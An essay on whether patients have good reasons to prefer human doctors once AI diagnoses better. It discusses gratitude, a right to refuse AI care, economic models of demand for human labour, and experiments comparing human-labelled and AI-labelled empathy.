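The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* distinguishes being grateful *that* something happened from being grateful *to* someone for it. The first is little more than gladness, as when someone is grateful that it didn't rain on their wedding day. The second normally includes wishing the benefactor well and being ready to return the favour. A patient can be grateful that a program caught her blocked artery. But to be grateful to the program, she would have to wish it well, and it is unclear what that could mean unless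 things can go well or badly for it.

A minority of philosophers think gratitude doesn't require an agent. Karen Bardsley holds that gratitude can be fitting towards anything that gives someone an undeserved benefit, as long as the benefit doesn't come from an accidental or regrettable feature of the thing. Diagnostic software could easily meet both conditions, since its accuracy isn't accidental. Tony Manela replies that meeting them makes appreciation and praise appropriate, but not gratitude. Manela seems right about today's diagnostic tools, because an accurate map could also meet Bardsley's conditions, and it would be odd to feel indebted to a map.

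The case is harder for more independent systems, such as the networks of AI programs Ranisch and Salloch discuss, which pursue a goal through many steps and might order tests or adjust doses themselves. Some philosophers count this as a form of agency even without conscious experience, but Strawson's account also requires goodwill. Philosophers still disagree about whether a system that reliably aims at a patient's health has goodwill towards her or only acts as if it did.

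A patient treated by a machine could thank its designers instead. *Rage Against the Machine*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2023, considers whether feelings about machines are really about the people who made them. It leaves open whether they are only about those people, and whether feelings aimed at the machine itself are irrational. The designers may well have wanted to help patients, and she may still owe them gratitude if they also wanted to make money, since most philosophers accept that benefactors have mixed motives. But they never had this particular patient in mind, so thanking them is like thanking the inventors of a vaccine, which is sensible but much less personal than thanking a doctor.

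Doctors may deserve gratitude even though they are paid and have a duty to help. Many philosophers deny that people owe thanks for what they had a right to anyway. Segal (2025), in *Gratitude for What We Are Owed*, disagrees, using the example of a trained rescuer in a boat who sees a swimmer caught in a riptide. The rescuer has a duty to save the swimmer because she can do so without serious danger, yet the swimmer plainly owes her thanks. Segal argues that this is because some duties require people to show goodwill, by taking another person's ends as their own. Medicine seems full of such duties. A doctor who cares how the patient's life goes deserves thanks for it, even if a machine made the diagnosis she is reading out.

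Most philosophers think that a sincere attempt to help can deserve gratitude even when it fails, which fits the way families thank the doctors of patients who have died. So gratitude to a doctor isn't a mistake just because a machine is more accurate, unless the doctor refuses to use the machine's help.

Having someone to thank is probably the weakest of the four reasons for wanting a human doctor. Gratitude is usually pleasant and can make illness less lonely, but it also brings a sense of debt and dependence. Some people would rather ask about an embarrassing rash without taking up anyone's time. Thanks may well matter more to the doctor than to the patient.

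### When the machine is much better

Susskind doubts that people would still prefer a human doctor's diagnosis no matter how good machines became. Economists call such a preference "lexicographic", meaning that no improvement in the outcome, however large, could outweigh the preferred process.

Suppose a patient's preference for a human doctor is an ordinary one, to be weighed against her interest in a correct diagnosis. Let *H* be how much a correct diagnosis matters to her, *d* the machine's chance of getting it right minus the human doctor's, and *c* the value she places on having a human do it. She should choose the human only if *c* is greater than *d* × *H*.

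Suppose a patient values a correct diagnosis of her chest pain at 100 points and being diagnosed by a human at 5. If the machine is 2 percentage points more accurate, she loses 2 points on average by choosing the doctor, which is less than the 5 she gains, so the doctor is worth choosing. If the machine is 30 percentage points more accurate, she loses 30 points and should choose the machine. For a mild rash, where a correct diagnosis is worth only 10 points, the same 30-percentage-point gap loses her only 3 points, and she can reasonably stay with the doctor. A large gap in accuracy therefore outweighs the preference for a human when the stakes are high, which is when people tend to say they most want one.

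The calculation assumes that whoever makes the diagnosis also provides everything else. If a machine makes the diagnosis and a doctor talks to the patient, then empathy, solidarity and having someone to thank are still reasons to want a doctor, even if the machine diagnoses far better, but they are not reasons to want a human diagnosis. Responsibility is harder to separate from the diagnosis, because it's unfair to blame someone for a decision she could not control. It is still a reason to have identifiable people answer for the machine.

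Moral limits are more durable, at least in theory. Susskind points out that a belief that only humans should do something can survive any improvement in outcomes if it doesn't depend on outcomes, but he expects people to find such beliefs increasingly hard to keep. This seems right for diagnosis, since laboratories have long used machines to analyse blood and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the patient. The belief that only humans should decide is more plausible when the decision is whether to keep someone alive, because that depends on what makes a life worth continuing as well as on the prognosis.

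People's tastes may also change, and Susskind suggests that they could even come to prefer the automated process for its own sake. Ranisch and Salloch describe how technology can change moral expectations too. They note that medicine's moral expectations already changed greatly in the second half of the 20th century, when patients' right to decide for themselves displaced the idea that the doctor knows best. Future patients might regard an unaided human diagnosis as we regard surgery with unwashed hands. Such a change would weaken any reason that rests only on preference, but it wouldn't show that today's moral beliefs are wrong, because a change in belief is not evidence that the new belief is better.

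### The right to refuse AI

Some patients will want a human to diagnose them. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed in 2020 that patients should have a right to this. Hatherley (2024) distinguishes two versions of the right in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems*. The weak version lets patients refuse a diagnosis made entirely by a machine, and the strong version lets them refuse any diagnosis that involves a machine.

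Ploug and Holm defend the strong version mainly on political grounds. They think people should be able to act on rational concerns about the future of society, for example that AI will outmatch physicians or that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis. On this view, a patient may refuse AI diagnosis even if she accepts that it is more accurate, much as someone might boycott a cheap and excellent product.

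Hatherley objects that this argument would justify too much. Patients have long had rational concerns about "managed care", in which insurers control costs partly by limiting treatment, but those concerns don't give them a right to be treated outside it. The strong version of the right also becomes impractical once AI is built into scanners and heart monitors. Hospitals would have to run parallel systems with and without AI, which would take money and staff from other patients.

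In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) argue that a patient who tells a hospital not to send her records to a particular company has a strong claim, because she is asking it to refrain from something. Her claim to an equally good service without AI is weaker, because it requires other people's time. They also point out that refusal can be rational for people from groups that are scarce in the data used to build or test the system. Such a patient may be seeking a better outcome, so evidence that the system works well for people like her should change her mind.

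How much a refusal affects other patients depends on how many people refuse. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, and a doctor needs 20 minutes to diagnose a patient but only 5 to check a machine's diagnosis (invented figures). If 50 patients refuse the machine, they use an extra 750 minutes of doctors' time, enough to check 150 other patients' diagnoses, though the clinic could probably spare that time.

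The bigger cost is keeping doctors who can diagnose without AI. A hospital might have to employ and train a pathologist for the handful of patients who refuse AI each month. The fewer who refuse, the more each one costs and the less practice the pathologist gets. A respondent in the pilot survey *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* wondered whether anyone could still refuse once human skills had faded. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (2026) argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only where a clinically reasonable alternative exists. Charging these patients the full cost would make human diagnosis a luxury, while spreading the cost would make other patients pay for a service that is probably worse.

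According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, British patients can refuse treatment for any reason, but it's less clear that the law lets them stop a laboratory from using AI to read their tissue samples.

Ploug and Holm have since pointed out that patients who refuse AI give up its benefits, and that people may stop using the right to refuse as those benefits grow. In 2023 they argued for a right to a second opinion, which could come from another, independent AI system. They also argued that patients should have a right to a decision made by AI alone where human involvement would probably make the outcome worse. But Holm (2024) still lists "human only" care among the rights patients may need.

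A right to talk to a human would serve most of a patient's reasons for wanting a human doctor better than a right to a human diagnosis would. Doctors would also have time for these conversations. If the machine diagnosed everyone in the imaginary clinic, the doctors would save 15,000 minutes. They could talk with each of the 1,000 patients for ten minutes and still have 5,000 minutes left.

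## Economic models of demand for human service

Patients may have good reasons to want to talk to a human doctor, but doctors can make a living from this only if people spend enough on it. Economists disagree about how much people would spend once machines did most other things cheaply, mainly because they disagree about what else people would find to buy.

### Why cheap machines could create work for people

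The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, argues that AI could increase demand for human service even if machines could produce everything that people do. Automation makes goods cheaper, which raises people's real incomes because they can buy what they bought before and have money left over. As people get richer, their spending shifts towards things with a high "income elasticity", meaning that demand for them grows faster than income. Imas thinks that many of these things belong to what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services whose value depends partly on a human being involved, such as teaching, nursing and therapy. As spending moves to this sector, jobs move there too.

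Suppose, as an invented example, that a family spends $80 a day on goods and $20 on human services. Machines then halve the price of goods, so the same goods cost $40 and the family has $40 to spare. If it spends $10 of this on more goods and the other $30 on more services, it now spends $50 on each. The share spent on human services has risen from 20% to 50%, even though the family also buys more goods than before.

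Farming is the standard example. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today, although farms produce far more food. People can only eat so much, so as they got richer they spent a smaller share of their income on food, and workers moved into manufacturing and later into services. Economists call such shifts "structural change". Imas cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that income effects, the changes in what people want as they get richer, explain over 75% of past structural change. Price effects explain about a quarter, and arise because services such as haircuts take as long as ever and so become more expensive compared with factory goods.

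This estimate is weaker evidence that demand for human doctors will last than it seems, because it measures how much more people spend on services as they get richer, but not how much of that spending is for the human provider. Services grew during a period when only people could provide most of them. Richer families bought more of doctors' time, but they may have done so because they wanted health and had no other way to get it. Those families would switch to a machine as soon as it worked better.

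Imas acknowledges this gap. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he said that his argument holds only if "a human is not a horse". Farmers replaced their horses with tractors because they cared only about getting the field ploughed. Imas gave a doctor's job as an example of one that might be different. Suppose machines do everything except give the diagnosis and support the patient. If patients would pay more for a human to do these two tasks than for a fully automated service, the job belongs to the relational sector, even though talking to patients was never the main part of it. Imas added that nobody has the data to say which jobs would meet this condition.

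### A model in which human service takes almost all spending

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, explains how a mild taste for human service could come to dominate an economy in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He writes about "human-intrinsic" goods, which by definition need a human to provide them, such as a live concert. In his model, a person's satisfaction, or utility *u*, depends on the quantity *K* of machine-made goods and the quantity *L* of human service:

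u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

As *K* grows, e^(−K) shrinks towards zero, so machine-made goods can add at most 10 to someone's utility, and human service at most 1. People in this model value human service only modestly and could live quite happily without buying any.

In a competitive market, prices are proportional to marginal utility, the satisfaction one more unit would add. Marginal utility is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human service. If L stays at 1 because the number of people doesn't grow, the marginal utility of human service stays at e^(−1), or about 0.37. Spending on each is its quantity times its price, and the labour share is the fraction of total spending that goes to human service.

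| *K* | Value of one more machine-made unit | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human service | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 99% |

In the last row, almost all spending goes to human service because people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them. Human service is no more satisfying there than in the first row.

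Human service is also a luxury in this model. Trammell calculates that when *K* is 5, people buy none of it until their budget reaches about 38% of the average. If time with a human doctor were such a luxury, poorer patients would see only the machine unless an insurer or the government paid for the doctor. So in countries where most people don't pay for their own care, demand for human doctors would depend as much on what voters and insurers will fund as on what patients prefer.

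### Why Trammell expects the opposite

Trammell doesn't think the economy will go this way, mainly because people keep inventing new things for machines to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same model to predict that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly all their money on singers. But people today spend almost nothing on singers, because they can also buy cars and smartphones.

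Forethought's essay adds this to the model by letting the ceiling on what machine-made goods can offer rise over time. Call the ceiling *N*:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

One more machine-made unit is now worth e^(−K/N). If inventions keep *N* equal to *K* as *K* grows, this value stays at 0.37, the same as for human service. The labour share is then 9% when *K* is 10 and 1% when *K* is 100. The result therefore depends on whether invention can keep up with production.

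Trammell's favourite evidence that new products can take sales from an existing one is Coca-Cola. The company can limit the supply of its original drink to whatever quantity earns the most, which puts it in a stronger position than workers. Even so, the drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%, because other companies kept inventing new sodas.

Imas replies that labour's share of the whole economy may fall, but argues only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. He also considers performers the wrong comparison, because education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He points to the very rich, who buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food, as a guide to what people want when they have plenty of money.

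In a comment under the essay, Trammell answers that rich people today can choose only from goods that already exist. Studying them to predict how people will spend after centuries of invention is, he argues, like studying a rich man in medieval England to predict the budget of an American earning $40,000 in 2026. Both economists cite Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods. Yet the US labour share fell as the country grew richer, because new technology kept creating uses for capital.

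Trammell has the stronger argument about the economy as a whole, because comparing rich and poor people at one moment can't account for goods that nobody has invented yet. The case of doctors is less clear. Medicine has grown enormously since the Middle Ages while singing has not, so a Mongolian singer may be a poor guide to the future of doctors. But medicine grew while patients had no alternative to human care, so its size doesn't show that they want a human to provide it.

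### Other things to spend money on

Like human time, natural beaches and historical artefacts would stay scarce. Another category is what Trammell calls "contest goods", such as weapons, lawyers and advertising, where the point is often to have more than a rival. If both sides in a lawsuit can afford a thousand times more legal work, each may still want all of it.

Trammell also lists goods that people might never tire of, including extra years of life. A rich patient might spend her money on machine-designed drugs that keep her healthy, and then on better ones, before she paid for a longer talk with her doctor. Health care could then take a growing share of spending while the human part of it shrank. Patel raised such a drug in the interview as an example of demand that nobody can measure yet, because the product doesn't exist.

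### The time that a human takes

Another of Trammell's arguments is that human service takes up the customer's time as well as the worker's. His second formula covers this:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Here *L* is the fraction of a person's time spent on human service, from 0 to 1, and *N* is the quality of the machine-made alternatives. An hour spent on one can't be spent on the other. Whenever N(1 − e^(−K)) is greater than 1, the best choice is to spend no time on human service, even if it is free. Trammell thinks that a rich passenger who prefers a driverless Waymo wouldn't take a free Uber.

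Suppose a machine can diagnose a patient instantly, while a doctor would take an hour, including the wait, to give her the same diagnosis. She will see the doctor if she values that hour more than an hour spent on anything else. In Trammell's units, the hour with the doctor is worth 1. If *K* is 2 and *N* is 1, the alternative is worth 0.86, so she sees the doctor. If better entertainment then raises *N* to 2, the alternative is worth 1.73, so she uses the machine and stays at home.

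This is convincing for a repeat prescription or a mild rash, and many people already find such visits a nuisance. It is much less so for serious illness. The formula fixes the value of an hour with a human at 1, but a woman who has just learned that she has cancer might value an hour with a good doctor at 5 or 10, and she probably gets little enjoyment from her other pastimes. Much of the lost hour may also be waiting, which could shrink if machines took over diagnosis and freed up doctors' time.

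The argument suggests that people would have fewer human consultations and save them for when they were most frightened. That may not be enough to employ today's doctors. As an invented example, suppose a doctor can offer 1,500 hours of conversation a year. A town of 30,000 people would need 100 doctors if everyone wanted five hours a year, but only 20 if everyone wanted one, even if patients valued human doctors very highly.

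### Buying human time for status

Some people expect human labour to keep its value as a sign of status. If machines could give everyone a perfect watch, owning one would no longer show that someone was rich. Having a person cook one's dinner still would, because each person has only 24 hours in a day. More wealth can't satisfy everyone's wish for status, since one person can rise in rank only if another falls. On this view, the rich would keep hiring people mainly because human time would be one of the few things that not everyone could have.

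Imas has some evidence for part of this. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group of others couldn't have it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. They seemed simply to like having what others lacked. A later experiment with art prints suggests that people get less of this pleasure from things made with AI.

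Trammell doubts that competition for status would preserve labour's share of income. In Forethought's essay, he points out that besides hiring servants, people can compete by owning impressive businesses, as when billionaires start rocket companies, or simply by being richer than each other. Those who compete by investing will end up with more of the world's wealth than those who compete by hiring servants, so their tastes will have more influence on demand.

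Patients' desire for status is a particularly weak basis for a medical career. It would support some private physicians for rich families, but most people don't see a doctor to impress others, and many prefer to keep their visits private. Patients who did pay for status would be paying partly because other people couldn't have that doctor. Someone who went into medicine to serve the sick might be unhappy to be in demand for that reason.

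### What doctors would earn

Even if people kept hiring doctors, they might pay them much less. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing that could replace the work (its value in other uses). If a consultation takes $3 of computing, a doctor who offers the same consultation can't charge much more than $3. In the model, labour's share of national income also tends to zero.

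A tiny labour share doesn't have to mean low wages. About 60% of national income now goes to wages, according to Patel. If the economy became 20 times larger and labour's share fell to 3%, workers would receive the same total as today. Doctors might then live as well as they do now, and better if machines made goods cheap, while the owners of machines became vastly richer. However, a doctor's income also marks her place in society, and her standing would fall a long way even if her pay stayed the same.

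Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that computing can't fully replace some work. People value sport because human beings struggle and achieve something in it, so it's hard to say what a computer would have to do to provide the same thing. If patients want a human to sit with them for similar reasons, the price of computing doesn't limit what they would pay for that. But what other people charge still does, because nurses and counsellors can offer comfort too, as can many people who have lost other jobs to machines.

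Thompson and colleagues also question Restrepo's conclusion that workers would end up better off. They cite earlier work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that wages tend to fall when automation takes over workers' most expert tasks, because more people can then compete for the work. Diagnosis is among doctors' most expert tasks, so automating it could lower their wages.

### Whether doctors stay in charge

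In *Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Health Care Value Chain*, Dranove and Garthwaite (2024) look at how this might happen in American medicine. In 1974 the health economist Victor Fuchs called the physician the "captain of the team", because doctors decide which tests and treatments patients get. They are also well paid for it. The average American physician earned nearly $350,000 in 2017, and half of all physicians were among the top 2% of earners.

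Dranove and Garthwaite think doctors could lose both their role and their income. If a machine can reach a diagnosis from a scan or a blood sample, a technician can carry out its instructions. If someone has to question the patient to learn the history, AI makes that person more valuable, but a nurse practitioner or physician assistant may do it as well as a doctor. These workers might not earn much more for it, because training for their jobs is easier and more people would enter them. The savings would then go to patients, clinics, or the companies that own the AI.

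Radiologists look the most exposed to automation because they bill mostly for reading images, while general internists bill mainly for seeing patients. Dranove and Garthwaite warn that internists are exposed too, because other staff can also talk to patients. Their chapter comes from a September 2022 conference, before ChatGPT's release, and they assumed that a person would have to gather the patient's information for the machine. Google's AMIE has since taken histories by itself in the Boston trial, so internists now look more exposed than they did to Dranove and Garthwaite.

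The way American insurers pay doctors is one of several things that could slow the change. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, sets the relative fees for different services mainly by the time and resources they take, and most private insurers copy it. These fees wouldn't automatically fall when AI made a doctor's expertise less valuable, which could leave doctors with less work. Suppose an insurer pays $150 for a visit to a doctor, and a nurse with AI can do as well for $90. In an ordinary market, the doctor could drop her price to $95. If her fee is fixed, the insurer has a strong reason to send the patient to the nurse.

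Doctors also have political power. In the 1990s, American insurers used algorithms to decide whether to pay for treatments that doctors ordered. Doctors and patients were furious, politicians took their side, and by the early 2000s insurers had stopped withholding payment from doctors who ignored the guidelines. Dranove and Garthwaite expect doctors to tolerate AI that helps them but fight AI that replaces them. They suspect that doctors would beat the insurers again, because patients trust doctors more than insurers. Trammell told Patel that the kind of licensing rules that protect some professions are probably transitional, because people have changed their political arrangements many times.

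Both could be right, since a transition that lasts 30 years would cover most of a doctor's career. But patients sided with doctors in the 1990s because they thought the insurer's algorithm was denying them good care. They may not do so again if doctors are keeping them from a more accurate diagnosis.

### Paying people to work

A government could pay to keep doctors in work if patients wouldn't pay enough. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, ask when this would make sense. They call jobs "nostalgic" if people do them only because customers prefer a human, even though a machine could do the work better and more cheaply. Such jobs can survive only if customers can tell humans from machines, still prefer humans when machines have a better record, and can afford human service. If too few jobs meet these conditions, so many people will compete for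 them that wages could fall below the cost of living.

Korinek and Juelfs then add the non-monetary benefits of work, such as structure, purpose and meaning. Someone who values these enough should go on working even if her work produces nothing of value. These benefits don't by themselves justify a government subsidy, because she already takes them into account and will accept lower pay to get them. They find two reasons for a subsidy. Work may have benefits for other people that nobody pays for, such as social ties or political stability. Workers may also underestimate how much good a job does them, as when a lonely man turns down work that would have made him happier.

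The right subsidy equals the combined monetary value of these two neglected benefits. Suppose an hour of a doctor's work gives society $10 of benefits that nobody pays for. It also gives her $25 worth of purpose, but she expects only $20. The subsidy should be $15 an hour, the $10 plus the $5 she overlooks. Harms reduce the subsidy, so a tax might be appropriate instead if a doctor gave worse diagnoses than a machine would and her patients didn't know it.

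This helps separate good reasons for a subsidy from bad ones, but the numbers would be very hard to find. Korinek and Juelfs admit that people may never agree on the wider benefits of work. They think it may be right to support jobs for those who want them during a transition, but that in the long run society should give everyone a basic income and find other ways to provide purpose and companionship. It's also hard to see why the subsidy should go to doctors in particular, since jobs that need much less training can give people structure and purpose.

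### Being wanted is not enough

These models are mainly about spending, employment and wages. They don't show whether the remaining jobs would be worth doing. Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo's model may leave out the fulfilment that people get from work. Korinek and Juelfs include it, but they assume each worker gets a fixed amount of it per hour, however useless the work becomes. Their model therefore can't show work becoming less fulfilling, though a doctor who got her sense of purpose from curing people may not get the same from an hour in which she cures nobody.

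Demand for a doctor can also come from sources that do nothing for her self-respect, such as a law that requires her signature or clients who like having a physician others can't afford. An economist would record the same demand if patients came because she was a great comfort to them.

The essayist Clara Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, worries about how relational jobs would affect the people who do them. Today most workers can earn respect for what they do. If machines did everything except provide human company, Collier expects respect to depend more on whom people know and which group they belong to. She points to societies that already worked this way. The nobles at Versailles spent their days gossiping and quarrelling over rank. Rich women in an American city in the 1980s raised money for charities without caring much whether the money achieved anything, and one said,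 "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying." In a close-knit Italian American neighbourhood in 1950s Boston, boys could be bullied for doing too well at school.

By contrast, Collier finds that workers in ordinary jobs value being skilled, respected and useful. A 2025 analysis of life stories that older Americans told in the late 1930s found that work featured as prominently as family and community. People's fond memories were often of a job well done or the respect of their colleagues.

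The comparison with Collier's examples probably exaggerates the danger for medicine. None of those groups got their standing from helping strangers for pay. A doctor who comforts the dying would still be doing something difficult and useful, and could be better or worse at it. Nurses and hospice workers already do such work without becoming like courtiers.

But part of the worry does apply to doctors. At present, a shy doctor with an unfamiliar accent can win over suspicious patients by diagnosing them correctly. If every doctor used the same machine and gave the same diagnoses, patients would have to choose between doctors on other grounds. Many would choose a kind doctor, but some would choose a charming one or one from their own background, and the shy doctor would have lost her best way to overcome their suspicion.

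## Experiments that change only who is said to have given the care

The economic models require an assumption about how much patients value having a human provider for its own sake. Researchers try to measure this with label experiments, which change only who is said to have written a reply. If the same reply scores 9 out of 10 with a human label and 8 with an AI label, the one-point difference comes from what people believed about the source.

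### Blind ratings and labelled ratings

In a blind comparison, people judge human and AI replies without knowing who wrote which, so only the words can affect their judgment. AI usually does well. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an early study in which researchers took medical questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer the public, and had an AI answer them too. Medical professionals preferred the AI's answer in 78.6% of 585 cases, and also found it more empathetic. AI may do well because it has a good formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues list ten tactics that people use to express empathy, such as paraphrasing what someone has said and telling them that their feelings make sense. They suggest that language models have learned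 a template of such tactics that people like, and use it repeatedly.

Researchers have to vary both the words and the label to compare their effects. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) did this in *AI can help people feel heard*, using Microsoft's Bing Chat, which is now old. People described a complex situation they were dealing with and got a reply from either the chatbot or another person. The label naming the reply's source could be true or false. People felt more heard by the chatbot's replies than by the human ones, but they felt less heard by any reply they thought came from an AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people felt equally heard by both when the labels were accurate.

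Festor and colleagues used the same design with relationship advice, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. Readers rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they would be with the advice. The averages from the first experiment show how to separate the two effects.

| | Readers think a human wrote it | Readers think an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A human wrote it | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| An AI wrote it | 4.13 | 3.91 |

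The effect of the words is the difference down each column, which is 0.49 points in the first and 0.39 in the second. The effect of the label is the difference across each row, which is 0.12 or 0.22 points, too small to pass the strict statistical test that the researchers had chosen. Unlike in the Bing Chat study, AI advice still beat human advice when both were honestly labelled, by 0.27 points.

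Nearly a third of the original participants could not remember which label they had seen. Festor and colleagues left them out of the analysis, but worried that the label had made little impression on the others too. In a second experiment, they repeated the label on every page with a small picture of a person or a robot. The AI label now lowered overall ratings by 0.31 points, only about half as much as the AI's wording raised them. The penalty therefore depends partly on how prominent the label is, and a line of small print under a clinic's message might lower ratings very little.

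But those readers were judging advice meant for somebody else. They might have cared more about who wrote it if the relationship had been their own.

### Sympathy for one's own troubles

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which they asked a total of 6,282 participants about events in their own lives. They sent everyone AI-written replies, but told some people that a human had written them and others that an AI had. People who thought a human had replied found the reply more empathic and supportive, and had more positive feelings and fewer negative ones afterwards. The result held across several language models and different reply lengths and delays.

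In the first study, the researchers told some of the 725 participants that their partner was an AI and the rest that it was another participant. Each person wrote about a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while the partner supposedly wrote back. The human label raised empathy ratings by 0.34 standard deviations, a modest effect. A randomly chosen person from the human-label group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the AI-label group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

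The effect also depended on what the reply offered. In some of the studies, researchers had the AI write replies that stressed understanding the person's feelings (cognitive empathy), sharing them (affective empathy), or caring about the person and wanting to help (motivational empathy). As Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* explains, people rated the understanding replies almost the same whether they were labeled as human or AI. They rated replies that expressed shared feeling or care higher when those were labeled as human. Participants seemed willing to believe that a machine understood them, but not that it felt anything or cared. This is close to what philosophers say about the limits of machine empathy, and it suggests that the preference for human replies is more than a general dislike of computers.

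Some participants who were told a human was replying suspected, without prompting, that an AI had helped. That suspicion alone led them to find the reply less empathic and less supportive. If the same happens in medicine, doctors who write their own messages could lose credit for them once patients know that software often writes such messages.

Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many chose to wait, expecting a human to understand them better, care more and leave them less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. The Harvard Business School AI Institute quotes the researchers as saying that people were willing to wait "a substantial amount of time" for a human. Some chose to wait just to have a human read what they had written, with no reply. Waiting is easier, though, when the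 trouble is in the past, and a patient with a new lump in her neck might find any delay unbearable.

Participants in these studies preferred sympathy from another participant, an anonymous stranger with no medical training. The results are good evidence that people value human sympathy, but they give no reason to think it has to come from a doctor.

### The replication and a test of choice

*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the first study with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the 272 people left after exclusions, the effect was 0.47 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the original. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the human label would give the higher rating about 63% of the time. The label again made a clear difference to affective and motivational empathy, and a smaller difference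 to cognitive empathy that could have been due to chance.

People found the replies very empathic even when they thought they were talking to a machine, and slightly more so under the human label. Zhao gives slightly different averages in the text and in the statistical output, but in both, the AI-labelled replies were above 8 out of 10 and the human-labelled ones around 9. The suspicion effect did not clearly reappear. The sample may have been too small to detect it, or, as Zhao suggests, people may have grown more relaxed about others using AI to write.

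Wenger and colleagues repeatedly asked participants to imagine a painful event, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep, and then pick a reply from one of two decks of cards, honestly labeled "human" and "AI". In three studies, participants chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, a real but weak preference, but they rated the AI's replies higher. In the second study, where undergraduate assistants wrote the human replies, the AI led by about 0.8 points on a seven-point empathy scale. In the third, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other people whom judges had rated as highly empathic, the AI's lead shrank to about 0.2, and participants chose the human deck slightly more often.

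A fourth study used participants' real troubles and found the same pattern. People would apparently rather have a human's sympathy even when they like the machine's version better. Economists would normally take the choice as the better guide to what someone wants, but these participants made many choices in a row and gave up nothing by making them. Some may have picked from both decks out of curiosity, which could have pushed their choices towards 50%.

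### Why easy sympathy may be worth less

Anat Perry, a psychologist who worked on the nine studies, has since offered an explanation in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), which proposes that real empathy changes what people expect from a relationship. A friend who spends an evening listening to someone's troubles shows that she is close to that person and will probably help again. Empathy is a weaker sign of this when it takes little effort, is automated or is outsourced to someone else. The account also explains why people rate a human's message lower once they think an AI has edited it. The edited words are weaker evidence of how much the sender cares, even though they may be better written.

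The effort matters because the sender gives something up. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, human empathy takes time, attention and emotional energy, while a chatbot spends none of these. A family doctor who phones a patient the evening after a miscarriage has given up part of her evening, and the patient can reasonably conclude that this doctor will look after her next time too. An automatic message could use the same words, but every patient with the same diagnosis would get one.

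Wenger and colleagues found mixed evidence for the idea that people value human sympathy because it is harder to give. Their participants thought the AI's replies had taken more effort than the human ones, which is odd if the idea is right. But apparent effort counted for more when it came from a human. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with a full point more empathy for human replies and only about 0.6 for AI replies.

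A bigger difficulty is that the people in Rubin and colleagues' studies were never going to meet their correspondent. They could learn almost nothing about future help from a stranger's kind message, and even less from a stranger who only read their story. They may have been following a habit that makes sense among friends but not here. Or they may value another person's attention for its own sake, in which case Perry's account is incomplete.

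The account predicts that the human label matters most with a family doctor whom the patient expects to see for years, and least with an emergency doctor she will never see again. If so, experiments with one message from a stranger underestimate the value of a long relationship with a doctor and overestimate the value of a human in the brief encounters that make up much of modern medicine.

### Medical advice with different labels

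Medical experiments are harder to interpret, because a label can change how accurate people think the advice is as well as who they think gave it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 2,280 people read short online exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, wrote the replies, and a physician edited them. Some participants read that the author was a physician, others an AI, and others a physician working with an AI.

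People rated advice labeled as a physician's as more empathic and more reliable than advice whose label mentioned AI, by a little under 0.3 standard deviations in the first of two experiments. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the physician label would give the higher rating about 58% of the time. People found the advice equally easy to understand under every label. In the second experiment, they were also less willing to follow advice that involved AI. They rated advice credited to a physician and AI together no higher than advice credited to AI alone, which suggests that doctors may not keep patients' confidence by supervising AI.

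At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly written the replies. About 19% did so after reading advice attributed to a physician and 18.5% after reading advice attributed to an AI, practically no difference. Saving a link doesn't commit anyone to using the service, but the result is a reminder that people's behaviour can differ from their ratings.

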